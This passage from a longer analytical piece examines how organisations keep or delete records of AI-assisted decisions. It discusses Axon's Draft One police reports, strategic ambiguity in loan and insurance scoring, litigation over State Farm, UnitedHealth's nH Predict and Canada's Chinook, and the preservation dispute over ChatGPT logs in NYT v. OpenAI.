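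Commentators sometimes assert the motive without evidence. In a model essay from ComplexDiscovery's training exercise, an imaginary student argues that the people setting retention periods have frequently heard about the cost of discovery, and that a log is therefore the first draft of its operator's defence. Questioned by an imaginary tutor, the student withdraws the claim about motive but still maintains that somebody designed the log, often for reasons of cost or speed, and that the design limits what anyone can later learn from it. That seems about right for most deployers. An engineer who logs one request in a hundred to save storage may never have thought about a lawsuit, but an applicant's record will still be missing in 99 cases out of 100.

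Researchers could test indirectly why a firm deletes its records. Suppose a lender uses similar models to decide who gets advertisements and who is refused a loan, and no law covers the prompts in either case. If the lender deletes prompts to save storage, it should delete both sets after about the same time. If it keeps the advertising prompts for two years and the loan prompts for 30 days, storage can't be the explanation, and fear of claims becomes more likely.

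## Police reports drafted by AI without a saved draft

Axon, a US company that makes Tasers and police body cameras, also makes Draft One, software that uses AI to write police reports. Until December 2025, Draft One did not save what the AI had written. Axon is unusual because one of its managers explained publicly why it didn't keep that record.

Prosecutors and judges use police reports to decide whether to charge or detain someone, though a report is not itself a consequential decision. The California Public Defenders Association told legislators that prosecutors usually rely almost entirely on these reports when they file charges, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025).

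### From body camera to report

Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes how the software drafts a report. When an officer stops recording, the camera uploads the audio and Axon's software transcribes it. Five minutes later, the officer can ask for a draft. He selects the recordings, enters the type of incident, the level of any charge and whether he made an arrest, and chooses a length. A language model then turns the transcript into a narrative, normally in the first person. It works from the audio and not the video, so it leaves bracketed gaps for details that nobody said aloud.

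The officer edits the draft and types his name under a statement that he has reviewed it and will testify to its accuracy if needed. He then submits the report in Axon's records system or copies the text into another company's system.

Suppose an officer asks a man, "So you pushed her?" and the man says "yeah", as people do to show that they are listening. The final report reads, "He admitted pushing her." The AI may have taken the "yeah" as a confession, or the officer may have added the sentence because he remembers the man nodding. In mid-2025, a defence lawyer could have obtained the recording, the report, and log entries for the officer's request and signature, but not the AI's draft, which disappeared when the officer closed the window.

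AI tools do make mistakes of this kind. A healthcare worker told California legislators that an AI tool had described a patient with HIV as an intravenous drug user after the patient mentioned pine needles in the yard.

Axon offers safeguards against careless editing. A department can have the software insert absurd sentences, such as one about a spy network of trained squirrels, and block the report until the officer removes them. The department can also require officers to change a minimum share of the words, set between 10% and 40%. But moving words counts as changing them, so an officer could meet a 10% requirement on a 400-word draft by moving one 40-word sentence. Without the draft, a supervisor could not tell this from a real correction.

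### What the records requests turned up

In spring 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sent public records requests to dozens of police agencies that it believed were using Draft One, asking for reports, logs, settings, contracts, policies and emails with Axon. In July, EFF concluded that neither a police chief nor an independent researcher could meaningfully audit the software's use. EFF opposes police use of AI to write reports, which is a reason for some caution, but it based its conclusions largely on documents from the agencies and Axon.

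The logs recorded only when an officer requested a draft, when an officer signed the statement, and when someone changed the settings. Administrators could look up one officer or one piece of evidence at a time, but could not list every use across the department. EFF had no particular officers in mind, so it asked for the logs of whichever users came up first when a clerk typed M, J or S. Monroe County, New York, sent logs that did not mention Draft One.

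Police in Lafayette, Indiana, replied that they had no way to list their AI-written reports. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida requires officers to disclose the software's use at the end of each report, so it searched for the words "Draft One" and found more than 3,000 reports from about four months. Police in Frederick, Colorado, could find theirs while an automatic disclosure was switched on, but not after they switched it off.

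Axon had a list of the Frederick police department's AI-written reports, which the department itself lacked. When a Politico reporter asked for the reports in August 2024, an Axon representative first suggested going through officers' logs individually. The company then said it tracked these reports internally, and it exported the data. It later gave the department code to make such lists itself.

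### "Disclosure headaches"

In a recorded discussion, someone asked Axon's senior product manager for generative AI whether anyone could later see which parts of a report the AI had suggested. He answered that Axon did not store the original draft, "by design", because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for its customers and attorneys' offices.

US prosecutors must give the defence evidence that could help it, including evidence the police hold. If an AI draft contained a false confession, prosecutors might have to hand over the draft even if the officer had corrected the error. The remark is therefore direct evidence that a developer considered the other side's access to a record when deciding not to keep it, as expected under the liability argument.

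The manager's "headache" remark is weaker evidence that Axon wanted to hide mistakes. The headache could be the work of finding, redacting and handing over thousands of drafts. The manager also said that customers would not have to worry about extra copies circulating. Axon gives a similar reason in its guide, saying it holds the text in the officer's browser tab to avoid storing reports outside the department's records system. The concern about sensitive text is reasonable, but a department could address it by saving the draft in its own system.

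Another Axon director defended the design by comparing it to a word processor, arguing that an officer typing a report doesn't have to save every version, so he shouldn't have to save the AI's. The comparison works for the officer's own edits. If he writes "shouted" and then changes it to "yelled", both words are his, and a lawyer can ask him about them.

EFF replies that Draft One adds a second author. A closer comparison would be a colleague who was not at the scene, listened to the recording and wrote the report for the officer to correct and sign. A defence lawyer would want to see the colleague's version and could call the colleague as a witness, but nobody can put Draft One under oath. Few people would expect a typist's drafts to be kept, but a typist taking dictation is not supposed to add anything, whereas Draft One selects what to include and may draw inferences.

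The officer's signature and the surviving recording don't replace a saved draft, though Axon could cite both in its defense. The signature makes the officer responsible for the sentence about the confession but doesn't show whether he checked it. A lawyer can use the recording to establish that the man said "yeah," but not whether the officer or the software turned it into an admission. She also couldn't count on recreating the draft, because a language model may produce different text the second time and Axon may have changed the model.

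EFF warns that an officer caught in a contradiction could claim that the AI wrote the false part, and that nobody could easily disprove it without the draft. The missing draft can also hurt an honest officer, who would find it just as hard to prove that the AI did write the false part.

### Axon's own use of the drafts

Axon recognised that drafts were useful for finding errors. Its June 2025 *FAQ* describes to customers a project to compare AI drafts with the reports officers submitted. A language model would summarise the edits, and another pass would remove personal information. Axon would use the results to improve the software, and could keep the summaries for up to seven years unless a customer asked it to delete them sooner.

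Axon could therefore learn that officers often added missing items of evidence, but a defendant could not find out what the officer in his own case had added. This resembles the policy of logging, fixing faults and soon deleting, except that Axon kept a summary of what it learned. It also casts doubt on any claim that Axon had no practical way to capture a draft, at least for the agencies in the project.

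Axon's later note, *Detailed Description of Use Case*, describes a system that learns each department's preferred style from pairs of drafts and finished reports. Axon deletes its working copies within six hours and keeps only rules that appear in more than 60% of a department's pairs. The threshold protects privacy, because details of one case are unlikely to recur that often. It would also filter out a false confession that appeared in 1 report in 100.

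### What California requires

Under California's SB 524 (Penal Code section 13663), in force since 1 January 2026, a police agency must keep the first draft of a report written with AI for as long as it keeps the official report. It must also keep an audit trail that identifies the person who used the AI and any video or audio the report was based on. The report must state that the agency used AI and name the program, and an officer who has checked the facts must sign it.

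Some summaries of SB 524 overstate its requirements. The law firm LCW's *SB 524 Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI-Assisted Police Reports* tells agencies to keep all drafts and record who made edits, but the statute requires neither. It defines the first draft as the initial document "produced solely by artificial intelligence", and the official report as the final version the officer signs. The July 2025 version of the bill would have required the audit trail to identify anyone who changed a report, but legislators later removed that requirement.

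The statute also provides that an AI draft is not the officer's statement. A defence lawyer therefore can't treat the AI's sentence "He admitted pushing her" as something the officer said and then took back, though she can still ask why the officer deleted it. This addresses part of the police's worry about keeping drafts.

The Peace Officers Research Association of California, which represents police, objected that defence lawyers would exploit the disclosure and that keeping "all drafts" would be expensive. The bill required keeping only the first draft. Legislative staff reported in *SB 524* (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, 2025) that costs might be minor for each of the state's roughly 600 agencies but could exceed $150,000 in total, or about $250 per agency.

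Storage would be a small part of the cost of keeping drafts. An 800-word draft is about 5 kilobytes as plain text, so 3,000 of them would take about 15 megabytes, far less than an hour of body-camera video. Agencies would still have to pay people to write policies, train officers and answer requests for the drafts.

### The draft becomes optional

The bill's sponsor had told legislators that Draft One already had everything the law required. EFF disagreed, pointing out that police would need Axon to change the product, save the drafts themselves or stop using it. On 11 December 2025, three weeks before the law took effect, Axon released a feature for keeping original drafts, which it said "supports new legislation" (Axon, 2025).

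According to the user guide's section "Original AI-generated draft retention report", the software saves the unedited text that the officer reviewed before inserting it into the police report. Administrators can download this text, and the system logs downloads and deletions. Draft retention is off by default, which Axon says avoids storing drafts before a department has updated its policies. By May 2026, administrators could also run a report on Draft One's use across their department. EFF had been unable to find this option a year earlier.

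| Part of the record | California's law | Draft One in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who used the AI | Required | Logged |
| Recordings used | Required | Logged |
| First AI draft | Required | Saved if the department switches this on |
| Officer's intermediate edits | Not required | Not saved |
| Officer's typed or spoken notes to the AI | Not required | Logs show only whether he gave any |
| Model version | Not required | Not among the log entries Axon lists |

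Before the AI writes a draft, the officer can type or dictate extra details for it to include. Axon doesn't store these notes, which leaves a serious gap in the audit trail. If the officer dictates "he admitted pushing her", the sentence will appear in the saved draft, which Axon labels as AI-generated, and a lawyer may wrongly blame the AI for it. A department can even let officers produce a draft from notes alone, with no recording, and Axon would then have no stored source for the report.

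A department could also lose drafts through a setting that deletes a draft when the department deletes the recordings behind it. If a California agency kept recordings for two years and reports for ten, the setting would delete the draft eight years too early. Axon warns departments not to use this setting where they must keep reports longer than evidence.

No one seems to have published a count of the California agencies that have switched the feature on, and the statute sets no specific penalty for failing to keep a draft. Departments haven't always used optional safeguards. Drawing on reporting by Mother Jones, Marketplace's *Police depts. are quietly disabling AI report safeguards* (2025) found that many departments trying Draft One were not disclosing its use.

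### How much the mandate explains

Utah acted before California. Its SB 180, in effect from 7 May 2025, requires a policy on AI, a disclaimer on AI-written reports, and the author's certification that the report is accurate. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) does not list keeping drafts among the bill's provisions. Axon added the option to save drafts only after California's law required it, and its release notes link the feature to that law. This is good evidence that a specific duty to keep a record can change a product within months, even when the duty falls on the deployer rather than the developer.

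Axon offers draft retention only to US state and local police. Sainsbury (2026) reported in October, in *AI and the police. Axon's phantom officers and a vanishing audit trail*, that Australian law enforcement agencies had spent $400 million on Axon's products and that AI report-writing was next. Under the terms in Axon's May guide, Australian police who adopted Draft One could not switch on draft retention. Axon may extend the feature, but it evidently did not treat saved drafts as a basic part of the product after building it.

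Lenders and hospitals may not have the same motive. Axon is a developer describing what it thought its customers wanted, and police have disclosure duties in criminal cases that lenders do not. There is little direct evidence of customers' own reasons. After a records request, an administrator at the Frederick police wrote to Axon, "We love having new toys until the public gets wind of them," but that concerns publicity more than lawsuits.

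It is also unknown whether saved drafts lead to fairer outcomes. Researchers could compare California's drafts with the signed reports and count how often officers correct the AI, but they would probably need the agencies' cooperation. California exempts police narrative reports from public disclosure, and its agencies may well treat the drafts the same way.

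## Leaving the decision rule unclear on purpose

Axon's software did not save its drafts, so a lawyer often couldn't tell whether the officer or the software had written a questionable sentence. Even a lender that logs every score can create similar doubt about whether a person or the software refused a loan, by never writing down how much the score counts.

In *Ambiguity as Strategy in Organizational Communication* (1984), Eric Eisenberg, who studies communication in organisations, used the term *strategic ambiguity* for being deliberately unclear to achieve a goal. For an AI decision, this means leaving a rule or a responsibility unstated so that several explanations of it remain available. Eisenberg thought ambiguity was sometimes useful. People who disagree can still work together under a vague goal, and an organisation can change course without contradicting itself. But a speaker can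 also use ambiguity to deny having meant something.

An applicant may be unable to find out the rule for other reasons. Under *secrecy*, the lender has a rule and hides it. *Strategic ignorance*, which the sociologist Linsey McGoey analysed in *The Logic of Strategic Ignorance* (2012), means making use of what nobody knows, for instance to deny liability, and it can involve taking care not to find out. *Technical opacity* is a property of some models. Jenna Burrell explains in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) that a model may combine so many inputs in such complicated ways that people can't follow it even with full access. Here is the refused loan in all four versions:

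| Version | What the lender does | What the applicant would learn from full disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Refuses people below 50 but tells her only that it considers many factors | The cut-off of 50 |
| Strategic ignorance | Avoids checking how often officers depart from the score, in case the answer is embarrassing | That nobody checked, though an analyst still could if the records exist |
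| Technical opacity | Hands over scoring model 3.2 and all its data | How to reproduce the 41, but not a simple reason for it |
| Strategic ambiguity | Tells officers to "take the score into account" and never says how much | The words "take the score into account" |

A court can order a lender to reveal a hidden cut-off, but it can't order the lender to reveal how much weight officers should give a score if nobody ever decided that. An analyst could still estimate the weight officers gave the scores in practice if the lender had recorded what they did with thousands of them. Strategic ambiguity therefore works best when the lender has no such records.

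### Two accounts of one score

Suppose a lender tells investors that its system handles 95% of applications and has allowed the company to halve its number of loan officers. A year later, some refused applicants sue. The lender's lawyers write that a trained officer makes every decision and that the system's score is only one of the things the officer considers.

If the lender's policy had been "refuse below 50 unless you can give a written reason", the lawyers would have struggled to make that argument. If it had been "give the score no more weight than the credit file", investors might have wondered how the system could replace so many officers. Because the policy is "take the score into account", the lender can plausibly defend both statements.

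Organisations that are sued sometimes argue that the software was responsible, not any person. Michigan officials did this in the litigation over MiDAS, a state system that accused people of unemployment fraud. Cen and colleagues report that a federal appeals court rejected the argument because the officials had introduced the system, overseen it and enforced its findings. In *People v. Wakefield*, New York's highest court held that the defendant could challenge TrueAllele's DNA results by questioning its developer, without seeing the code, partly because human analysts chose settings and reviewed results. A judge who disagreed with that reasoning pointed out that the developer had testified, "TrueAllele does the work, we don't."

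### Why class actions favour the human account

In a US *class action*, a few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same complaint. If an unfair score cost 2,000 women $3,000 each, none of them would sensibly spend $50,000 on an expert to recover her own loss. Together, their losses total $6 million. To sue as a class, they must show that their claims share a question whose answer would help settle all of them. One such question is enough, as Willkie's *The Class Action Litigation Handbook* (2026) notes.

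The Supreme Court made it harder for employees to sue as a class in *Wal-Mart Stores v. Dukes* (2011). The plaintiffs sued on behalf of about 1.5 million women who had worked for Wal-Mart, claiming that it discriminated against them in pay and promotion. Wal-Mart let local managers make most of these decisions, which the Court considered the opposite of a uniform practice. Some managers might have been biased and others fair, so there was no single reason why the women had lost out. The Court said that a biased test used on every applicant, for example, could give a class the common question it needed.

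An AI score looks a lot like such a test. If the lender refuses everyone below 50, the 2,000 women can all ask whether the model scores women unfairly. If officers merely take the score into account, the lender can reply that the women dealt with 60 different officers, who may each have used it differently. The women would then have to show that the score led to their refusals, which is difficult if nobody recorded what the officers did.

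Even when a company uses a common method of calculation, claimants can fail to win class status, because for most claims over money they must also show that the common questions outweigh the individual ones. Courts reached different results in two cases against the insurer State Farm. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let nearly 200,000 homeowners sue as a class over underpaid claims, finding that a shared question about how State Farm valued their belongings outweighed any individual ones (Patti, *Calif. Homeowners Win Cert. In State Farm Underpayment Suit*, 2025). In April 2026, however, a federal appeals court voted 10 to 7 to undo a class covering 90,000 written-off vehicles, because State Farm was entitled to offer evidence that it had paid individual owners a fair price (Bloomberg Law, *State Farm Wins Bid to Decertify Totaled Car Value Class Action*, 2026).

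### State Farm and the claims handler's discretion

State Farm also relies on individual handling in *Huskey v. State Farm*, in which two Black homeowners allege that its software is more likely to flag Black customers' claims for extra scrutiny. They cite a 2021 survey of about 800 policyholders, which found that White claimants were almost a third more likely to have their claims processed within a month and Black claimants were 39% more likely to have to send extra documents. In September 2023 a judge let part of the case proceed. Bloomberg Law's *State Farm Must Face Race Discrimination Suit Over Algorithms* (2023) quotes her finding that the plaintiffs had plausibly connected State Farm's policy to the disparities.

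State Farm replies that, wherever its software sends a claim, the outcome depends on "factors unique to that claim and the discretion of the claim representative". It adds that even a racial gap across all its claims would not justify a class action, because no one could tell from the gap alone whether the software or the staff had caused it.

Overall delay rates can't show whether the software or the staff caused a racial disparity. Suppose 32% of Black claimants and 28% of white claimants wait more than a month. The software alone could cause this gap if it flagged 30% of Black customers' claims and 20% of white customers', and staff then delayed 60% of flagged claims and 20% of the rest, regardless of race. The staff alone could also cause it by treating the two groups differently, even if the software flagged both at the same rate. To find the cause, an analyst needs to know what the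 software produced for each claim and what the staff did next. Only State Farm, and perhaps its suppliers, can give the plaintiffs those records.

Finding out which tools State Farm had took months. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company* reports that in February 2024 the magistrate judge wrote that neither he nor the plaintiffs knew whether State Farm had such tools, and that "State Farm did not seem entirely sure". That sounds more like ignorance, perhaps ordinary, than strategic ambiguity. State Farm later identified almost two dozen tools, but its witnesses did not say what they were for or whether anyone had tested them for racial bias. Its lawyers objected that those questions went beyond the first stage of discovery, which the judge had limited to identifying the tools. The plaintiffs also failed to get most of the training materials,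 which might have shown how State Farm tells staff to treat the software's output.

State Farm then asked the court to decide on this thin record whether the case could proceed as a class action. In June 2025 the court refused and ordered the second stage of discovery. That stage was still under way in February 2026, and the court had not yet decided the class question.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

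UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, which provide US government health insurance through private companies. Its subsidiary naviHealth uses a tool called nH Predict to estimate, among other things, how long a patient will stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, patients and their families allege that the company used the tool in place of doctors to cut off cover. Federal law blocked most of their claims, but a contract claim survived because UnitedHealth promised in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. If UnitedHealth can prove that physicians made them, it will have a defence to the main claim and an argument against letting the case proceed as a class action.

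UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a "care support tool". About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve coverage but not refuse it. Only the roughly 122 physicians can refuse it, and UnitedHealth says they do so without relying on the tool. But the company acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates for reviewing whether a patient should stay.

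The tool could matter a good deal in that role because it influences when a physician reviews a patient's coverage, even though the criteria stay the same. Suppose a patient stops meeting Medicare's criteria on day 14. If nH Predict estimates a 14-day stay, the coordinator may schedule a review for that day, and a physician then ends her coverage. If it estimates 20 days, she might be covered for six more days.

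The plaintiffs allege that naviHealth set targets for keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length, and disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from the predictions. For a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to an average over many patients, though, staff would have had more freedom in each case.

On 9 March 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents that could be used to test these accounts. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) covers documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions. It also covers how naviHealth assessed, paid and disciplined the staff who made recommendations, and how much UnitedHealth expected to save on this kind of care. Elkins refused to order disclosure of the tool's source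 code, rules and data, and left for later the question of whether the tool makes coverage decisions.

She also allowed requests for documents from before July 2019, when UnitedHealth began using nH Predict, so the plaintiffs can compare its practices before and after. She cited a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and the tool. The increase suggests that nH Predict led to more refusals, but UnitedHealth began using naviHealth's staff and procedures at the same time, so they could be responsible instead.

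The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) has since reset the deadline for the plaintiffs' expert evidence on the class to September 2026. In August the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence to class-wide damages, according to the *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026).

The 90% error rate often cited for nH Predict, including by Cen and colleagues, is an allegation by the plaintiffs (Mealey's, *Magistrate Rules On Discovery Motion In Suit Alleging Insurer Illegally Employs AI*, 2026). It appears to be the share of appealed refusals that reviewers reversed. The plaintiffs also say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. On those figures, patients would appeal 200 of every 100,000 refusals and win 180, and nobody would re-examine the other 99,800. The share of wrongful refusals could therefore be anything from 0.18%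 to 99.98%. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so 90% is probably too high. A reversal also doesn't prove that the tool's prediction caused the refusal.

Michigan's auditor general reviewed more than 22,000 of MiDAS's fraud findings, not just the ones people had appealed, and found that 93% involved no fraud.

### Chinook's deleted spreadsheets

Chinook, the Canadian immigration department's software, is a weaker example of strategic ambiguity because the department has described it consistently. Officers use this Excel-based tool to view many visa applications at once and choose reasons for refusal from prepared text. It can also display a risk indicator from a separate program. The department says Chinook doesn't assess evidence or make decisions.

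In *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024), applicants for a study permit and visa challenged a refusal, arguing that the way Chinook condensed and displayed their application had constrained the officer's judgement. They wanted the spreadsheet, the officer's working notes and any risk score, but the department deletes all Chinook-generated material daily. The Federal Court held that the spreadsheet was unnecessary because it only arranged information from the main case file. It found the notes at most marginally relevant, and the risk score irrelevant because the applicants had never received one. The court accepted that the software had not constrained the officer. It wrote that systematic daily deletion "may not reflect best practice", but ordered no change.

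The applicants could not check the department's description of Chinook in their own case. The main file would show what information was available, but not what the officer saw in the spreadsheet or what had been cut short. A saved copy of the spreadsheet might have supported the department, for instance by showing that the officer had every important fact in view.

Chinook's prepared reasons could also make a refusal harder to challenge. An officer must contact an applicant before refusing them over doubts about their honesty, but not before refusing them for insufficient evidence. Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, a lawyer in these cases, says that the language of insufficient evidence is replacing the language of doubt in refusals. The applicants in *Jahanian v. Canada*, also decided in 2024, tried to raise this problem, but their lawyer conceded that they had done so too late.

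### Ordinary reasons for an unclear rule

These rulings don't show that anyone at State Farm, UnitedHealth or the Canadian department left a decision rule vague for the legal benefits. People can have ordinary reasons for leaving a rule unstated.

Some judgements are hard to turn into rules. If a self-employed applicant had a bad year because she was ill, an officer may sensibly take this into account without being able to say how many points it is worth. Officers may also apply the same score differently, with one treating a 41 as final and another looking further, even though no manager planned the difference. And people can game a published rule. If the lender announced that a bank balance above $2,000 added five points to the score, some applicants would borrow $2,000 for a day.

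These reasons explain an unclear rule better than they explain a missing record. A lender that fears gaming could keep its rule private and still write it down for its staff. An officer who can't state a general rule can still note what he did in one case and why. A lender whose officers decide differently has especially good reason to record what they do, because some of them are probably making worse decisions than others.

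Override rates are a good first test of how much the score matters. If officers change 1 in 4 of the suggested outcomes, they are clearly using their own judgement. If they change only 1 in 200, the score may determine nearly every outcome, or the officers may be reading each file carefully and usually agreeing with the score.

An analyst could separate those two explanations by comparing applicants on either side of the cut-off. People who score 49 and 50 should be nearly identical risks, so officers who judged for themselves would refuse them at similar rates. If officers refuse 190 of the 200 people who scored 49 but only 50 of the 200 who scored 50, the refusal rate falls from 95% to 25% over one point, which would be hard to explain except by the cut-off.

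Targets can show what an organisation expected its staff to do. In the Houston teachers' case, the school district argued that principals kept the final say over dismissals and that the software's scores were only one factor. The court found this hard to reconcile with the district's goal of removing 85% of teachers rated ineffective and its practice of judging principals on whether they met their removal targets.

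Sales material and forecasts are useful too, but their meaning depends on how the tool was expected to save money. If UnitedHealth expected nH Predict to save money through quicker paperwork, that would fit its description of the tool as support. If it expected savings from shorter stays, it presumably thought the tool would change what happened to patients.

This evidence concerns whether the score determines the outcome, which can happen without anyone meaning to hide it. To show that the lender was vague on purpose, an applicant would need something closer to evidence of intent. She might find an early version of the policy with a cut-off of 50 that somebody later deleted on legal advice, or learn that managers had approved incompatible descriptions of the system for investors and for the court. An audit trail that recorded policy changes could reveal the deleted cut-off, unless the lender's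 lawyers kept it privileged.

### The nearest human takes the blame

When a company says a human made the decision, it also identifies somebody to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person's position a *moral crumple zone* in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human may similarly absorb the blame, despite having had little control, which protects the system's reputation.

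The loan officer could easily end up in this position. He approved the refusal, and the lender can truthfully say he was free to change it. But the income of 5,200 was not on his screen. If he had 200 files to review in an eight-hour day, he would have an average of 2 minutes and 24 seconds for each. His manager might also question him whenever he overrode the score and never when he agreed with it.

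A partial record could make things worse for the officer. If it shows only his name and that he spent 40 seconds on the file, he looks careless. A fairer record would also show what information he could see, how many files he had that day, how often his colleagues overrode the score, and what happened to those who did. If the office overrides 0.5% of scores and managers have reprimanded the three officers with the highest override rates, the managers would bear most of the responsibility. If colleagues with the same workload override 10% without getting in trouble and he has never overridden one, he would bear more of it.

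If the plaintiffs are right that naviHealth punished staff for departing from the tool's predictions, its coordinators could be in the same position as an officer whose manager discourages overrides. But some people blamed for a system's failure did have control. The driver in *Benavides v. Tesla* had been pressing the accelerator himself, while the subpostmasters in the Horizon cases had much less control over the accounts they had to answer for.

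## Privacy, trade secrets and cost as reasons not to keep records

A lender that deletes its logs early can give reasons other than avoiding blame. The logs contain customers' bank statements, they could help a competitor or a fraudster, and they cost money to maintain. Staff may also write less frankly if they expect a stranger to read their notes. Each of these reasons can justify deleting some of the record, but often only a small part.

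### What data protection law asks for

The best privacy argument for deleting records is that it protects applicants. Three months of bank statements can reveal where a woman worships, what medicine she buys and whether she is paying a divorce lawyer, and she gave them to the lender only to get a loan. Once the lender deletes her file, nobody can steal, browse or subpoena it. If the lender instead keeps a million such files for years so that a few hundred people can contest a refusal, the other applicants bear a risk for their benefit.

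Two principles in Article 5 of the GDPR limit the personal data an organisation can keep. Under *data minimisation*, it may use only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. Under *storage limitation*, it may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as that purpose requires. Neither principle sets a fixed period, but a lender that needed bank statements only to decide on a loan would have to delete them soon after the decision. Finding errors and answering complaints are also legitimate purposes, however, and the AI Act's six-month minimum for logs will give lenders another reason to keep some data.

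The right to erasure also has exceptions, including for data an organisation needs for a legal claim. If the lender no longer needs the applicant's file but she needs it for a claim, Article 18 lets her require the lender to store it and stop using it for most other purposes. She has to ask before the lender deletes it, so this right helps only people who already suspect a fault.

Much of the loan record contains nothing personal about the applicant, including the model version, the text of prompt 14, the settings and the cut-off of 50. The authorisation entry names only staff. Her bank statements reveal far more about her life than the two income figures needed to show the dropped digit. The lender could delete the statements after a few months, keep the two figures, and still resolve her complaint.

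### The New York Times v. OpenAI

The best-known dispute over AI logs concerns ChatGPT conversations rather than decisions about applicants. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying its articles to train AI models, and other publishers brought similar cases. The news organisations wanted ChatGPT's logs to find out how often it reproduced their work. OpenAI normally erased chats within 30 days of users deleting them.

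In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI keep everything, but asked whether it could set deleted chats aside or anonymise them, and if not, "why you can't, as opposed to why you would not". OpenAI cited its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world. According to *Order* (Wang, 2025), OpenAI had still not said by May whether it would set the chats aside without a court order. On 13 May Wang ordered it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it.

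In its objection, OpenAI (2025) called the order "sweeping, unprecedented" and said it threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of users without evidence to justify it. District Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he considered it a "permissible inference" that some people would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. If he was right, the surviving logs would understate infringement. Suppose ChatGPT reproduces an article in 1 of every 1,000 chats that users keep and 5 of every 1,000 that they delete, and users delete a fifth of all chats. The true rate is 1.8 per 1,000, but the rate in the surviving chats is only 1 per 1,000.

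Some users also objected. Aidan Hunt, who said he had given ChatGPT highly sensitive personal and commercial information, asked to join the case and argued that the order amounted to mass surveillance. Wang refused, replying that she had only told a private company to keep certain data for a lawsuit. Hunt still had a fair complaint, because people had deleted chats believing they would disappear. OpenAI was arguing for its users' privacy, but it also had its own reasons for not wanting the newspapers to see the chats.

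The two sides later agreed to end the broad duty on 26 September 2025, about four and a half months after it began. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) required OpenAI to keep what it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI also had to keep saving the logs of accounts linked to a list of web domains, many of them news sites, wherever the users were. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan (2025), in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, conclude that a company facing a conflict between preserving evidence and protecting privacy should set data aside instead of destroying it.

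The parties next disputed who could read the logs. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* says the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million, after removing details that identified people. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reported that OpenAI had drawn them at random from December 2022 to November 2024, and that they included no chats from its business customers.

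OpenAI wanted to search the sample of 20 million chats itself and hand over only the relevant ones. Its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) argued that, by the newspapers' own estimate, only 0.001% to 0.006% of the chats, or 200 to 1,200, might help them. Stein nevertheless upheld Wang's order on 5 January 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that chats without any newspaper content could still bear on OpenAI's defence of fair use, a copyright rule that permits some copying. Wang had relied on the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order as safeguards.

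Removing names may protect users less than it seems to. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* argues that people can often trace "anonymized" data back to individuals. A chat about a rare illness in a small town could identify its writer even without a name.

Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text. A month later, Wang's *Opinion & Order re: Monaco Deposition* (2026) found that OpenAI had not properly prepared its witness on this subject. He had spent between two and five hours preparing for three topics, and OpenAI's lawyer objected more than 200 times during his deposition. Wang allowed more questioning and postponed a decision on penalties.

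In July, the newspapers suing OpenAI asked the court to sanction it (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They allege that OpenAI deleted or compressed billions of conversations, replaced millions of those they had selected for the sample, and blacked out so much of the rest that the logs were unusable. They also say it falsely claimed that it couldn't search its data. OpenAI replied in August that the newspapers had mischaracterised events and were complaining about routine practices (Mealey's, *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion*, 2026). The court doesn't seem to have ruled on the request yet. As of November, it also hadn't decided whether OpenAI's copying was fair use (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

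The privacy objection would be much weaker if our loan applicant asked only for her own file, because the lender could give it to her without exposing anyone else. It would be stronger if she asked for thousands of other applicants' files to prove discrimination, but she would probably not need their names or bank statements.

### Contracts that promise to store nothing

Some companies that rent a language model ask for *zero data retention*, which means the provider agrees not to store prompts or answers after responding, usually with exceptions for legal duties or serious abuse. OpenAI said in 2025 that the preservation order did not affect customers with these agreements.

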